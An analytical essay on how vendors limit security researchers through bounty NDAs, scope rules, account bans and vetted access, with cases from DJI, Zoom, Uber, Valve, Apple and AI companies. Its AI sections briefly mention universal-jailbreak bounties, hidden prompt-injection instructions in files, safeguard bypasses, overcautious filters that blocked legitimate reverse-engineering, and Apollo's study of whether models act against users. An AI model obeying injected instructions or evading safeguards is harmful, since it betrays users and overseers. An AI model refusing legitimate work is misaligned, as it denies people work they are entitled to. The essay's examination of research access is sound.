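DJI replied that its terms were standard, that they gave it time to fix flaws before the public heard about them, and that Finisterre had threatened the company when it would not meet his own terms. DJI did have a reason to want a delay, because strangers might have downloaded the same passports. But a contract that barred disclosure until a set date would have been enough for that, and letting Finisterre list DJI on his CV would not have made anyone's passport less safe. The rules DJI published afterwards don't set a date either. They let DJI decide at its "sole discretion" when, how and in how much detail to disclose a flaw.

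DJI also said it had paid almost a dozen other researchers who accepted its terms. If they signed the agreement Finisterre refused, the public has no way to find out what they discovered.

### Zoom and Jonathan Leitschuh, 2019

Jonathan Leitschuh, a software engineer who looked for security flaws in his spare time, found that a malicious link could make Zoom's video-conferencing software switch on a Mac's camera. The software also installed a small web server that stayed on the computer after the user deleted Zoom. Leitschuh reported this to the company on 26 March 2019 and gave it a 90-day deadline. Zoom offered him a bounty the next day, according to the timeline in Sherwood News (2019).

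The bounty came with an NDA through Bugcrowd. ProPrivacy's opinion piece *Zoom's handling of vulnerability disclosure highlights the dark side* points out that the NDA would have forbidden Leitschuh to describe the flaws even after Zoom had fixed them. He turned the offer down. CyberScoop's *Zoom flaw could enable hackers to activate Mac webcams without permission* reports that Zoom called the NDA standard practice, and the dates support this. Zoom took ten days to confirm the flaw, so it must have offered the contract before it knew how serious the flaw was. It seems Zoom ordinarily required permanent silence in exchange for a bounty, whether the bug was trivial or let an attacker hijack a camera.

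In *Zoom Vulnerability*, Schneier quotes Leitschuh, who describes a slow response from Zoom. The company held its first proper meeting about a fix on 11 June. Leitschuh quickly found ways around the fix it proposed. When the 90 days ran out on 24 June, Zoom had put in place only the temporary measure he had suggested in his first email.

The researcher published his findings in July. Zoom, which had known all the technical facts since March, first defended the design, saying it saved users a click, and rated the camera problem as low risk. Within days it agreed to remove the web server, but only after customers learned the facts and a public outcry followed. Its chief executive, Eric Yuan, admitted that "we misjudged the situation".

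Leitschuh could refuse to sign the NDA because he had another job and because Zoom required it only for payment, so he could still report the flaw without it. Felten similarly gave up the SDMI prize to publish.

### Uber's payment, 2016

Uber's NDA was worse than one that only imposes silence, because it falsely stated that hackers had taken no data. The hackers got into the ride-hailing company's servers in 2016, downloaded sensitive data and demanded payment. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Court Ruling on Bug Bounties Just Made the Internet Less Safe* recounts that Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, and his team tracked them down, paid them in return for signing the NDA, and presented the theft as part of Uber's bounty programme.

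The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was already investigating Uber's security because of an earlier breach, and Sullivan did not tell it about the new one. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the agency and concealing a felony. On appeal, his lawyers argued that the NDA had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The appeals court rejected this argument in 2025 and upheld the conviction.

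Infosecurity Magazine's opinion piece argues that the ruling criminalises honest researchers. This is a fair concern for people who find a flaw by accident outside any bounty programme and depend on the vendor to forgive them later. But the hackers who breached Uber copied personal data and asked for a ransom, which is very different from what Finisterre or Leitschuh did.

The DJI and Zoom disputes became public because the researcher in each case refused to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the Uber case, neither side had a reason to refuse, because the hackers wanted money and to avoid prosecution, and Sullivan wanted to avoid a scandal. The people whose data was stolen were not party to the agreement. Ordinary bounties can raise a milder version of this problem. Joan Antokol, a data-protection lawyer, told CSO that when an unvetted bounty hunter gains access to personal data held by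 a company, European law may require the company to report a breach. Alex Rice, HackerOne's co-founder, guessed that bounty work had triggered "a handful" of such reports in 2019, if any.

### Are the platforms selling silence?

CSO's investigation argued that the platforms had found a market for researchers' silence and had changed their business to serve it. Leitschuh told the magazine that many programmes seemed to be trying to buy researchers' silence. Katie Moussouris, HackerOne's former chief policy officer, called the result a perversion of bug reporting.

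CSO's best evidence was about PayPal, which told everyone who found a flaw to open a HackerOne account and accept the terms of its private programme. Those terms banned publishing anything without PayPal's written approval. PayPal promised not to sue people who followed the terms, but explicitly withheld that promise from anyone who reported a flaw another way. Someone who only wanted to warn PayPal, with no interest in a reward, still had to accept the NDA or risk a lawsuit. Rice had told CSO that HackerOne hosted no general reporting programmes that banned all disclosure. PayPal's programme was technically a private bounty, but it was also the only published way to report a flaw to the company.

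Moussouris also argued that such NDAs break ISO 29147, an international standard she co-wrote on disclosing flaws. Under the standard, vendors should give users enough information to judge their own risk. Rice replied that companies can follow the standard with the default configuration of HackerOne's product for receiving reports. Both can be right, since a vendor can change the configuration. Moussouris was not a neutral critic, because she ran a consultancy that advised companies on bounties, but she also stood to profit if HackerOne ever went public.

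The platforms defend private programmes as a first step. Rice argued that some organisations face legal and political obstacles to inviting reports from everyone, but can start with a few trusted researchers. HackerOne says it removes customers who take unreasonable action against researchers, and it had just dropped the online voting company Voatz, the first customer it had ever removed. In an undated post, Bugcrowd described itself as "pro-disclosure". Its staff try to talk customers out of non-disclosure for public programmes, but they run the programmes either way.

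Bugcrowd also compares private bounties to penetration tests, in which a company hires specialists to break into its systems and report only to the company. But companies normally pay penetration testers for their time, whatever they find. Bugcrowd pays a bounty hunter only for being first to report a flaw that leads to a change, and it expects the same silence from a hunter who reports the flaw second and is paid nothing.

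Palant suspected that many companies choose private programmes because they aren't ready to fix what researchers report, and would be embarrassed to show this in public. If so, a private programme could be a sensible place to practise, but it would eventually need to become public, and neither platform's disclosure rules set a date for that.

### Can a vendor enforce these terms?

Kendra Albert objects to making confidentiality a condition of reporting. Albert argues that companies now direct reports to a bounty platform and accept them only from people who agree to stay silent, possibly forever. The vendor gets to delay publication and no longer has to accept it afterward.

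An NDA restricts researchers much less when it is a condition of payment than when it is a condition of reporting. Leitschuh could refuse the money and keep to his 90-day disclosure deadline. If a company accepts reports only under an NDA, a researcher who wants to stay free to publish has to reach it another way, probably without legal protection, or publish without warning it. Publishing without warning is full disclosure, which vendors spent years trying to prevent. Some researchers refuse such terms. CSO quoted Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero, who wrote in 2019, "I refuse to agree to terms before reporting a vulnerability."

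Albert wants platforms to ban agreements that require non-disclosure, and tells researchers that contract law does not support some of the existing ones. General principles of US contract law suggest where those agreements are weak.

A contract needs agreement from both sides. US courts regularly enforce terms that a user has clicked to accept, so they would probably find that a researcher with a HackerOne or Bugcrowd account had agreed to its conditions. Courts are more sceptical of terms that a company only posts on its website. If a vendor writes on its security page that anyone who reports a flaw agrees to keep it secret, it would have trouble showing that a researcher who emailed a report without seeing the page had agreed.

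Each side must also give something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. Even a small bounty would be enough. But a company generally can't demand a new promise in return for something it already owes. Finisterre might have argued that DJI already owed him $30,000 because it had offered a reward, confirmed that his work qualified and awarded him that amount, so it couldn't then demand permanent silence. DJI would have answered that payment always depended on a contract. No court decided the question, because he turned down the deal.

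Courts also refuse to enforce some promises because enforcement would harm the public. The usual example is a contract that stops someone from reporting a crime to the authorities. HackerOne's code also makes an exception for legally protected disclosures to government agencies. These exceptions would help a researcher who wanted to tell a regulator about a hidden data breach, but would probably be much less help to one who wanted to give a conference talk about a flaw the vendor had already fixed.

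The contracts are also open to interpretation. HackerOne (2024) treats the content of reports as confidential, but excludes information that the receiving party already possessed. A researcher who found a flaw alone could plausibly claim to have possessed that information before any confidential exchange. This argument is harder to make at Bugcrowd, where researchers also assign their findings to the company. Researchers on HackerOne own their research unless a programme's terms provide otherwise, but the vendor's policy may still forbid publication.

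A non-disclosure term can keep researchers quiet even if it isn't enforceable. HackerOne can close any researcher's account at its own discretion and without notice, so it doesn't need to sue. A researcher who wants to know whether a clause is valid has to pay a lawyer, as Finisterre found, and the bill may be larger than the bounty.

### Secrecy about dangerous AI answers

AI companies have a better argument for secrecy than Zoom had. In September 2025 OpenAI invited vetted researchers to look for a "universal jailbreak" in GPT-5, a single prompt that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about biological and chemical dangers. The first to succeed would earn $25,000. The NDA covered "all prompts, completions [the model's answers], findings, and communications", according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025). In July 2026 OpenAI turned a later version into a permanent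 private programme and raised the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Participants still have to sign an NDA.

Anthropic's policy for people who report flaws in its own systems is, on paper, milder than OpenAI's terms. Anthropic asks them to coordinate the timing of publication with the company, which implies that publication will happen. OpenAI's terms don't imply this. Researchers' freedom under Anthropic's policy depends on what happens when they and the company can't agree on a date.

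The case for keeping the prompts and answers secret is strong. In ordinary software, published details of a flaw lose most of their value to attackers once the vendor repairs it. But useful instructions for making a pathogen, once posted, stay dangerous even after the vendor repairs the model that produced them. A person with no technical skill could also paste a universal jailbreak into a chat, and OpenAI might block one prompt and still be exposed to a slightly different version. A 90-day disclosure deadline makes little sense for such material, and permanent secrecy may be right.

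But "findings" and "communications" cover much more than dangerous material. On a plain reading, a participant who beat all ten questions could not tell anyone that they had done so, that OpenAI took six months to respond, or that it decided the result did not count. These facts would help an attacker very little. Learning that a jailbreak exists might encourage one, but OpenAI's offer of $50,000 for a jailbreak already suggests that the company thinks it possible.

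A government deciding whether to rely on a company's safeguards has a legitimate reason to want to know whether outsiders have defeated them, even without learning how. So does a hospital or university buying access to the model. Other AI companies do too, since NIST's work with Gray Swan found that attacks on well-protected models often work on weaker ones. An NDA that stops a researcher from warning a second company could leave that company's model open to the same attack.

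OpenAI could publish useful results without disclosing dangerous details or requiring the researcher to reveal any prompts. It could report how many people took part, whether anyone answered all ten questions, and how long the fix took. Gray Swan already does something similar with its contest results. OpenAI might reasonably ask for a few weeks' delay while it works on a fix, and an independent biologist could check that a summary contains nothing dangerous.

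The same problem affects organisations that test models without competing for a bounty. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be, evaluated GPT-5 for OpenAI in 2025 under an NDA. METR disclosed in its report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the text, and that no other report on its website had been subject to this condition. OpenAI had shared confidential information for the evaluation, so it had reason to check that METR didn't publish it by accident. But OpenAI could also have used its right of approval to block a conclusion it disliked. METR gave no sign that this happened, and its readers could at least take the condition into account, whereas a researcher in a private bounty usually can't tell anyone that there was a contract.

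## How does control over accounts and platforms limit what researchers test?

A vendor can limit unwelcome research without making anyone promise to keep quiet. It can declare a kind of flaw out of scope, so that researchers earn nothing for finding it. It can also close a researcher's account or reserve its best access for people it has chosen. Researchers can still speak freely, but they may have less to report because they couldn't do the work.

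### Vasily Kravets and Valve, 2019

Vasily Kravets, a security researcher in Moscow, found a flaw in Steam, the program that the games company Valve uses to sell and run games. Malicious software already on a Windows computer could use the flaw to take full control of the machine. Kravets reported the flaw on 15 June 2019 to Valve's bounty programme, which HackerOne ran.

Kravets reported a privilege escalation flaw in Valve's Steam client for Windows. HackerOne's staff, who screened reports for Valve, rejected his report the next day, according to his timeline in *Steam Windows Client Local Privilege Escalation 0day*, published by his employer, Advanced Monitoring. After he objected, HackerOne reopened the report, confirmed the flaw on 2 July and passed it on to Valve, then rejected the report again on 20 July. Valve's rules excluded attacks that required physical access to the computer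 or the ability to place files anywhere on it. Kravets said his attack did not involve files at all.

He told HackerOne that he would publish after 30 July, 45 days after his first report. On 2 August a HackerOne employee forbade him to, although the official position was that there was nothing to fix. He published on 7 August. HackerOne reopened the report but told him that Valve would not fix something it had ruled not applicable. Valve released a fix to all users six days later.

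Kravets had meanwhile found a second flaw and asked HackerOne what to do with it. Five days later he discovered that Valve's programme no longer accepted his reports, so he published that flaw too. HackerOne told Vice that it had never banned him from its platform (*Hacker Drops Steam Zero Day After Being Banned From Valve Bug Bounty Program*). This fits his account, since only Valve's programme was closed to him.

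Valve then rewrote its rules to accept flaws like these, but promised only to review Kravets's ban. It said it had meant to exclude only cases where someone used Steam to launch malware already on the computer, and blamed "misinterpretation of the rules" for the rejection, according to The Register's *Steam cleaned of zero-day security holes* (2019). Valve had paid 263 researchers more than $675,000 over two years, so it was not hostile to outside research in general.

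Valve's explanation is plausible, because HackerOne's screeners were applying a rule that someone else had written. Scope rules are also necessary, since a company can't investigate everything. But the rejection would probably have stood if Kravets had obeyed the instruction not to publish. He could keep testing Steam after Valve turned him away because it ran on his own computer, an advantage that researchers of AI models often lack. He also listed the exact file versions so that other people could check his claim. Another researcher, Matt Nelson, published a demonstration of the same flaw that day.

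### AI flaws with no clear recipient

AI products make scope harder to define because people disagree about what counts as a fault. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a document or a piece of code, and an AI tool that reads them may follow them. In 2026, GitHub, which hosts software projects, ruled out a common type of report about these attacks. If the user chose to give the tool the material, GitHub generally treats the result as the user's responsibility. It hosts more than 600 million repositories (project folders) and says users must decide which to trust.

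GitHub, like Valve under its original rule, excluded attacks that work only after the victim has let something harmful in. That is reasonable when someone downloads and runs a stranger's program, but less convincing for AI tools, which people often use to find out what is in a file they haven't read. GitHub still wants reports of attacks that bypass one of its security controls.

For the FLARE-AI survey, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts, nine of them from AI developers. Four of the systems belonged to AI companies, and each of those took reports only about its owner's products.

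| Reporting channel | What it accepts | Anonymous reports? | Public disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI bounty | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's content form | Safety incidents | No | No |

Suppose a researcher finds that a chatbot tends to invent doses of children's medicine. This isn't a security vulnerability in the usual sense, so three of the four channels are a poor fit. OpenAI might accept an example through its content form, but that is the only one of the four channels with no route to public disclosure. The researcher could also report the problem to some independent databases, such as the AI Incident Database, whichever company made the chatbot, but the people who run them can't fix the model.

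Other flaws have too many possible recipients. Several times, researchers asked the survey team where to send flaws that affected more than one developer. They often had to fill in several forms, which ranged from 7 to 53 fields. The survey found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same attack might work on the competitors' models. A flaw may also involve one company's model inside another company's product, such as Anthropic's Claude in the code editor Cursor, and most forms collect little more than the model's name.

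The only systems that did not allow public disclosure were OpenAI's content form and those of the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the research organisation MITRE, so organisations other than vendors also keep reports private. Nine systems allowed disclosure, but at least one of them, OpenAI's Bugcrowd channel, still requires researchers to get OpenAI's approval before they publish.

In response, the researchers built a form, also called FLARE-AI, that can send one report to many developers and databases. This would save a lot of retyping, but each company would still decide whether the flaw was within its scope.

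### Apple and Charlie Miller, 2011

Researchers can keep working after a vendor rejects a report, but losing an account can stop their research. Charlie Miller estimated that he had exposed more than a dozen serious flaws in Apple's products in four years, and Apple had never paid him for any. In September 2011 Apple accepted his share-price app, InstaStock, into its App Store. The app could also secretly run code that Apple had never approved, which iPhones were supposed to prevent.

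Apple expelled Miller from its developer programme a few hours after he revealed the iPhone flaw in November, according to The Register's *Apple expels serial hacker for publishing iPhone exploit* (2011). The programme's licence forbade developers to hide features in their apps, and Miller conceded that Apple had "every legal reason to do it", though he thought it rude. Apple also had to consider members of the public who might have downloaded the app. But getting the app past Apple's reviewers was part of Miller's proof, because it showed that a criminal could have done the same. New Atlas noted that Apple credited him with finding the flaw.

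Members of the programme could download new versions of Apple's software before the public did. Miller had used this access to check whether Apple had properly fixed the flaws he reported. Now he would have to wait for the public release, and if Apple had made a mistake, its customers would already be using the faulty version. Apple could slow his research but not stop it, because anyone can buy an iPhone.

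### When the product runs on the vendor's servers

Researchers can reach most commercial AI models only through an account on the company's servers. If the company closes the account, the researcher can no longer test the model or check whether a later repair works.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compares chatbots with older online services. People can use a search engine without an account, and many social media posts are public, so outsiders can study these services without the company's help. A chatbot's answers are visible only to the user and the company. The company therefore has more control over who can study its product, and it can see a researcher's attempts before the researcher writes them up.

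The company can also change the model. Anyone who kept the old files could repeat Kravets's test of Steam, but users of a hosted model may not know which version they are using, and they can't go back to an earlier one unless the company still offers it. If the company quietly fixes a fault, a sceptic who repeats the test won't find it.

In June 2026 Anthropic disabled two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all users after the White House ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Fable was still unavailable two weeks later. A report that people could bypass the models' safeguards had partly prompted the order, according to OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*. This gives AI companies a new reason to worry about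 such reports, because a published bypass could get a product suspended as well as embarrass the company. Researchers who rely on the same model for their own work might also hesitate to publish one.

Models that people can download are the main exception to these limits. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that most independent testing concentrated on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could run on their own machines without fear of suspension. Researchers chose OpenAI's models because they were powerful and widely used, and because the company often enforced its rules loosely. Llama 2 still had restrictions, and its licence ended if someone used the model's output in an intellectual property lawsuit.

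### Suspended researchers

Longpre and colleagues report that by March 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during research in the public interest. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had done so most often. Longpre and colleagues withheld most details to protect the affected researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't judge whether each suspension was fair.

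The one case they describe involved Reid Southen, an artist and one of their co-authors, whose tests found that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. He could not simply open new accounts, because the company blocked credit cards and email addresses, and the lost subscription fees could soon reach hundreds of dollars. Midjourney also threatened in its terms to pursue users who knowingly infringed someone's copyright if this cost the company money. That rule could deter people trying to show that the generator copies protected work, as well as counterfeiters.

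A company may suspend a researcher's account without meaning to punish a critic. Someone testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon has to ask it, and an automated system may not distinguish that person from a criminal. A company that never suspended anyone for such prompts would be careless, but researchers suspended by mistake may have no way to appeal. Longpre and colleagues examined the policies of seven companies and found evidence of an appeals process at only three: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. They wanted companies to offer researchers a technical safe harbor.

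Some researchers also limit their work before they are ever suspended. They study mild attacks instead of dangerous ones, or text instead of images, because they are unsure how the company will react. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, who were mostly already doing safety research. It could exaggerate the problem, since they were arguing for new protections, but it also leaves out everyone who was too worried to start.

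In 2026, some users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex received warnings or lost their accounts for "cyber abuse" after using it to reverse engineer (work out the operation of) other companies' products. One had been studying Samsung televisions. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the news site 404 Media, dates the first reports to 12 October. Two weeks later an OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and promised a fix. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code reported refusals but no bans.

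The explanation may well be true, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to protect Samsung. But an error in an AI company's filter can now let a television maker escape scrutiny, even if the maker has had no contact with the researcher. Some people who check what data their devices send to manufacturers have switched to models that run on their own computers, which removes the risk of a ban but may mean using a weaker model.

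### Who gets the less restricted models?

Some researchers avoid these obstacles because the vendor invites them to test. OpenAI, for example, recruits outside experts to a red-teaming network to test models before release. Invited testers can find a fault before it reaches the public, which someone testing from an ordinary account can't do. But the company chooses the testers and decides which model they can test and for how long.

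Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get into its access programmes. Less well-connected applicants might hear nothing. This could be due to favouritism or to a shortage of staff to read applications, but in either case a critic with no contacts at the company is likely to be left out.

In 2026 AI companies extended this kind of selection to the models themselves. OpenAI started a programme for vetted security professionals in February, with GPT-5.3-Codex. The standard model refused clearly malicious requests, while automated monitors watched for suspicious activity. These protections can block legitimate work, because a defender checking a network for weaknesses may need to make some of the same requests as an attacker. Researchers could ask to join an invite-only tier with more permissive models, according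 to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, but the company's usage policies still applied to them.

In April Anthropic restricted its model Mythos Preview to a handpicked group of technology and security companies because it feared the model's hacking abilities. It was the first AI company to do this with a new model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A week later OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which would go first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, nonetheless told reporters that nobody should be "in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

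Insiders continued to have more access than everyone else as the models improved. In August, OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber while leading models were refusing requests from many others, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that the company would release its next model, Astra, widely but let only a limited group of testers use its full hacking abilities. In biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions with OpenAI service agreements, which excludes researchers working alone.

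There is a strong case for vetting, because a model that finds weaknesses for a hospital's security team could find the same weaknesses for extortionists, and the company can't take back what they learn. But the cybersecurity programmes mainly serve people who want to use the model to defend other systems. Someone who wants to test the vendor's own claims, such as whether the full version of Astra is as well controlled as OpenAI says, needs the same access, but the vendor has much less reason to grant it.

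Governments have begun to take part in these choices. In June 2026 OpenAI restricted the release of its Sol model at the Trump administration's request (Winnipeg Free Press, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026). Government involvement might stop a vendor from favouring its friends, but it could also make researchers wary of offending officials as well as the vendor.

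### GitHub splits its bounty in two

Vendors also prefer people they know for a more ordinary reason. AI tools have made it easy to produce a long, confident report about a flaw that doesn't exist, and someone at the company has to read it. GitHub described a sharp rise in reports that showed no real security impact, and noted that some other companies had closed their programmes. It accepted the use of AI, but wanted researchers to check the results and supply a working demonstration.

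On 27 July 2026, GitHub split its bounty into a public programme and a permanent private one for proven researchers. The private programme pays $1,000 for a minor flaw and at least $30,000 for a critical one, compared with $250 and $10,000 in the public programme. Its members also get faster replies and closer contact with GitHub's engineers. Researchers qualify for the private programme by finding one critical flaw, two high-severity flaws, four medium ones or seven low ones. Newcomers without a good enough record on HackerOne can submit up to four reports to the public programme while they build one.

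GitHub (2026) said the change was meant to reward quality over quantity and give serious researchers more attention. This is better than closing the bounty, and published criteria are fairer than invitations that depend on whom a researcher knows. Four reports should be enough for a newcomer who has found a real flaw, provided GitHub recognises it. But GitHub also rates the severity of each flaw, so it decides who qualifies.

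The split could also affect publication. Private programmes on HackerOne don't allow disclosure by default, and GitHub did not mention disclosure when it announced the change. If GitHub keeps that default, its most capable researchers will move from a programme where they might publish to one where they normally can't. GitHub could avoid this by applying its public disclosure rules to both groups.

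### What can a critic lose?

In 2019, a researcher who offended Valve lost the chance to earn money by reporting flaws in Steam. Someone who offends an AI company could lose much more, because they may study its model in one project and use it as a tool in several others. A university group, for example, might use the same account to test a chatbot for bias, write software and run experiments unrelated to the vendor. A security consultant who loses access to a model with fewer restrictions may have to compete with rivals who still have it.

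None of the cases here shows an AI company expelling someone from a vetted programme for criticising it. In the closest case, the news site TechCrunch reported that five researchers had lost their places in OpenAI's cybersecurity programme in the summer of 2026. OpenAI told one of them that it was at fault, and SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* warns against seeing the episode as a deliberate tightening. But a researcher who loses access soon after publishing criticism can't easily tell an error from a punishment, and neither can one whose application gets no reply. That uncertainty may make researchers careful, even if the company has never punished anyone.

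Some invited testers do complain in public. In December 2026 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, said that OpenAI had narrowed its access during a four-month safety pilot. Apollo was studying whether OpenAI's models might act against their users and whether the company's safeguards would notice. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite answer. Because Apollo disclosed the restriction, the public can treat the eventual findings with caution. An established organisation can probably complain more easily than a student who hopes for an invitation next year.

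Anonymous reporting could help protect researchers, but in the FLARE-AI survey only Anthropic's HackerOne form, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database allowed it. Even an anonymous report about a hosted model usually has to include the prompts that caused the problem. If the company logs its users' prompts, it could search the logs to find the researcher's account.

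## Do payments, rankings and job prospects make researchers less critical?

A researcher who has an open account and has signed no NDA may still be less critical of a vendor that pays them or their employer. This influence is harder to detect than a contract or a ban, because nobody has to give an order and researchers may not notice that they have softened their views.

### Dan Geer and @stake, 2003

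Dan Geer was chief technology officer of @stake, a Massachusetts security consultancy that examined software for Microsoft. On 24 September 2003, he and six other experts published *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report on the dangers of Microsoft's dominance. They argued that a single worm could spread through most of the world's computers because nearly all of them ran Windows and shared its flaws. Spare machines with the same flaws would be no protection. They wanted society to use a mixture of systems, much as farmers grow more than one crop in case of blight.

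The next day @stake announced that Geer no longer worked there. The company said it had not approved his part in the report and did not share the report's "values and opinions" (Bridis, 2003, *Technology Firm With Ties to Microsoft Fires Executive Over Criticism*). Both @stake and Microsoft denied that Microsoft had asked for the dismissal.

Chris Wysopal, @stake's research director, said that staff debated security among themselves but that Geer had presented his own views as the company's. Geer disputed this, saying he had told reporters on a conference call that the opinions were his alone (Fisher, 2003, *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal*). An unnamed @stake official gave Computerworld a different reason for the firing, which Stormwalker (2003) copied to a mailing list in *More on Dan Geer*. The official said that Geer, as a corporate officer, should have known that Microsoft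 was a client, and that the firing was "a matter of ethics and respect for clients", not of the report's content.

A consultancy that reads its clients' private code does depend on their trust, and the public will naturally assume that a chief technology officer speaks for the firm. But @stake did not accuse Geer of revealing anything confidential in any of its reported statements, and Wysopal accepted the report's basic premise that a mixture of systems is safer. By "respect for clients", the official seems to have meant not criticising one in public.

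@stake said that Geer's employment had ended on the Tuesday, the day before the report came out, but he learned of it on the Thursday. James Mobley, the chief executive, said he had called Geer several times and that Geer did not call back until after publication (Verton, 2003, *CEO Responds on Firing*). If @stake had already decided by Tuesday to end his employment, an angry call from Microsoft about the published report can't have been the cause, though Microsoft might have heard about the report earlier.

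Geer thought nobody would ever establish whether Microsoft was involved, and suggested that a powerful company seldom needs to ask. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the report and sat on @stake's advisory board, said the pressure "might not have been overt, but it was there", according to eWeek's *@stake Axes CTO Over Security Claims*. Both men had reason to suspect pressure, but the known facts fit equally well with a nervous employer acting alone.

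Geer had made similar arguments in speeches and papers while at @stake and kept his job. This time he had helped to write a widely publicised report with Microsoft's name in the subtitle. The report was funded by the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that included some of Microsoft's biggest rivals. The CCIA said that the authors had reached their conclusions independently, and security researchers had warned about monocultures for years. Still, a group with a commercial interest in the criticism paid to publicise it, and Geer, the lead author, may have lost his job because of other commercial interests.

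Others were cautious too. Geer asked nine academics to sign the report, and all declined. He told Fisher that they enjoyed "the free speech benefits of tenure but not necessarily those of funding". That description doesn't fit at least one of them, Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University, who said he had other reasons for declining and was then an expert witness in a lawsuit against Microsoft. CIO magazine turned down the CCIA's request to send the report to its subscribers, and Mark (2003) noted in *Fired or Resigned?* that Microsoft advertised heavily in the magazine. The publisher told AP that the material seemed "a little one-sided".

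Geer kept speaking out after he lost his job, and he soon received plenty of offers and ideas for new projects. If his job loss deterred other critics, they were probably less prominent people who worked for other Microsoft suppliers.

### How hackers went from critics to colleagues

@stake had itself acquired some of Microsoft's loudest critics around 2000, when it took over L0pht, a Boston hacking group that had spent years exposing flaws in Windows. *From subversives to CEOs*, an abridged version of Goerzen and Coleman's history of the hacker underground, describes how the relationship changed.

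Hackers criticized Microsoft's security at conferences and on mailing lists throughout 1997. That summer, Microsoft employees met three of the critics over dinner in Las Vegas. One of them, Yobie Benjamin, called the dinner a good first effort, but another, Peiter Zatko of L0pht, said he had been ready to walk out after about seven minutes. The dinner did not stop L0pht from criticizing Microsoft publicly, and a couple of weeks later the group posted a long attack entitled "Windows NT rantings from the L0pht".

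Jobs may have been more effective at making researchers less critical. In 2002 Bill Gates declared security Microsoft's highest priority, and the company began hiring hackers. A member of L0pht described the new policy to Goerzen and Coleman as "If you can't beat them, hire them". One of the hires was Window Snyder, who had worked at @stake and who started BlueHat, a conference that brought outside hackers into Microsoft.

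Some hackers were employable partly because they had embarrassed Microsoft in public, and Michael Lynn used his Cisco talk to look for a job. Job prospects can therefore encourage criticism early in a career, when a researcher needs to be noticed, and discourage it later.

Goerzen and Coleman drew on dozens of interviews and on archives. These are good evidence of how hackers became professionals, but not of how many became less critical as a result. Microsoft was also putting more effort into security by then, so its former critics may have had less to complain about. The abridged history appeared in a publication run by Synack, a security company that has its own bounty platform and an obvious interest in stories about rebels who become chief executives. *The regimes of ethical hacking* (2025) describes a similar progression from full disclosure to bug bounties.

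### Paid by the bug

Most bounty hunters don't get a job like Snyder's. In *Bounty Everything*, Ellis and Stevens describe bounty hunting as piecework. Hunters are paid for each bug, on terms that vary greatly between companies, without the job security or access that a company's own security staff have. The study draws on more than 40 interviews, according to SIWPS, a Columbia University research institute that hosted its launch event.

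Ellis and Stevens's findings on working conditions suggest how a vendor could easily punish a critic, although they were not writing about criticism. Newspapers reported @stake's dismissal of Geer, but a company that is tired of a bounty hunter can stop inviting them to its private programmes, and the hunter may never find out why.

However, many hunters earn little from bounties, so they have little income to lose by criticizing vendors. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues surveyed 159 hunters, 115 of whom reported their yearly income from bounties. Of these 115, 90 earned less than $30,000, including 33 who earned less than $1,000, and 12 earned $75,000 or more. More than half of all the hunters surveyed spent ten hours a week or less on the work.

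These sums may matter more than they appear to. The largest group in the survey, 64 people, lived in South Asia, where $5,000 buys much more than in California. Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs—and money* reports that most bounties are closer to $200 than to $2,000 and mostly go to younger people in countries with low living costs. A payment that covers a hunter's rent for months might be a minor expense for the vendor.

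### What bounty hunters value and complain about

Akgul and colleagues studied hunters in three stages. They asked 56 people to list what mattered to them, condensed the answers into 54 factors, and had the 159 hunters rate each one. They also interviewed 24 people, for 43 minutes on average.

They then converted the ratings into scores. The estimated chance that a hunter ranks one factor above another is the first factor's score divided by the sum of the two scores. Among the benefits of bounty hunting, money scored 0.191, learning 0.170 and reputation 0.048. A typical hunter would rank money above reputation about 80 per cent of the time, but above learning only 53 per cent of the time. Career opportunities scored 0.091, sixth out of ten benefits, so jobs seem to be a weaker attraction than Microsoft's history suggests, at least for people already hunting.

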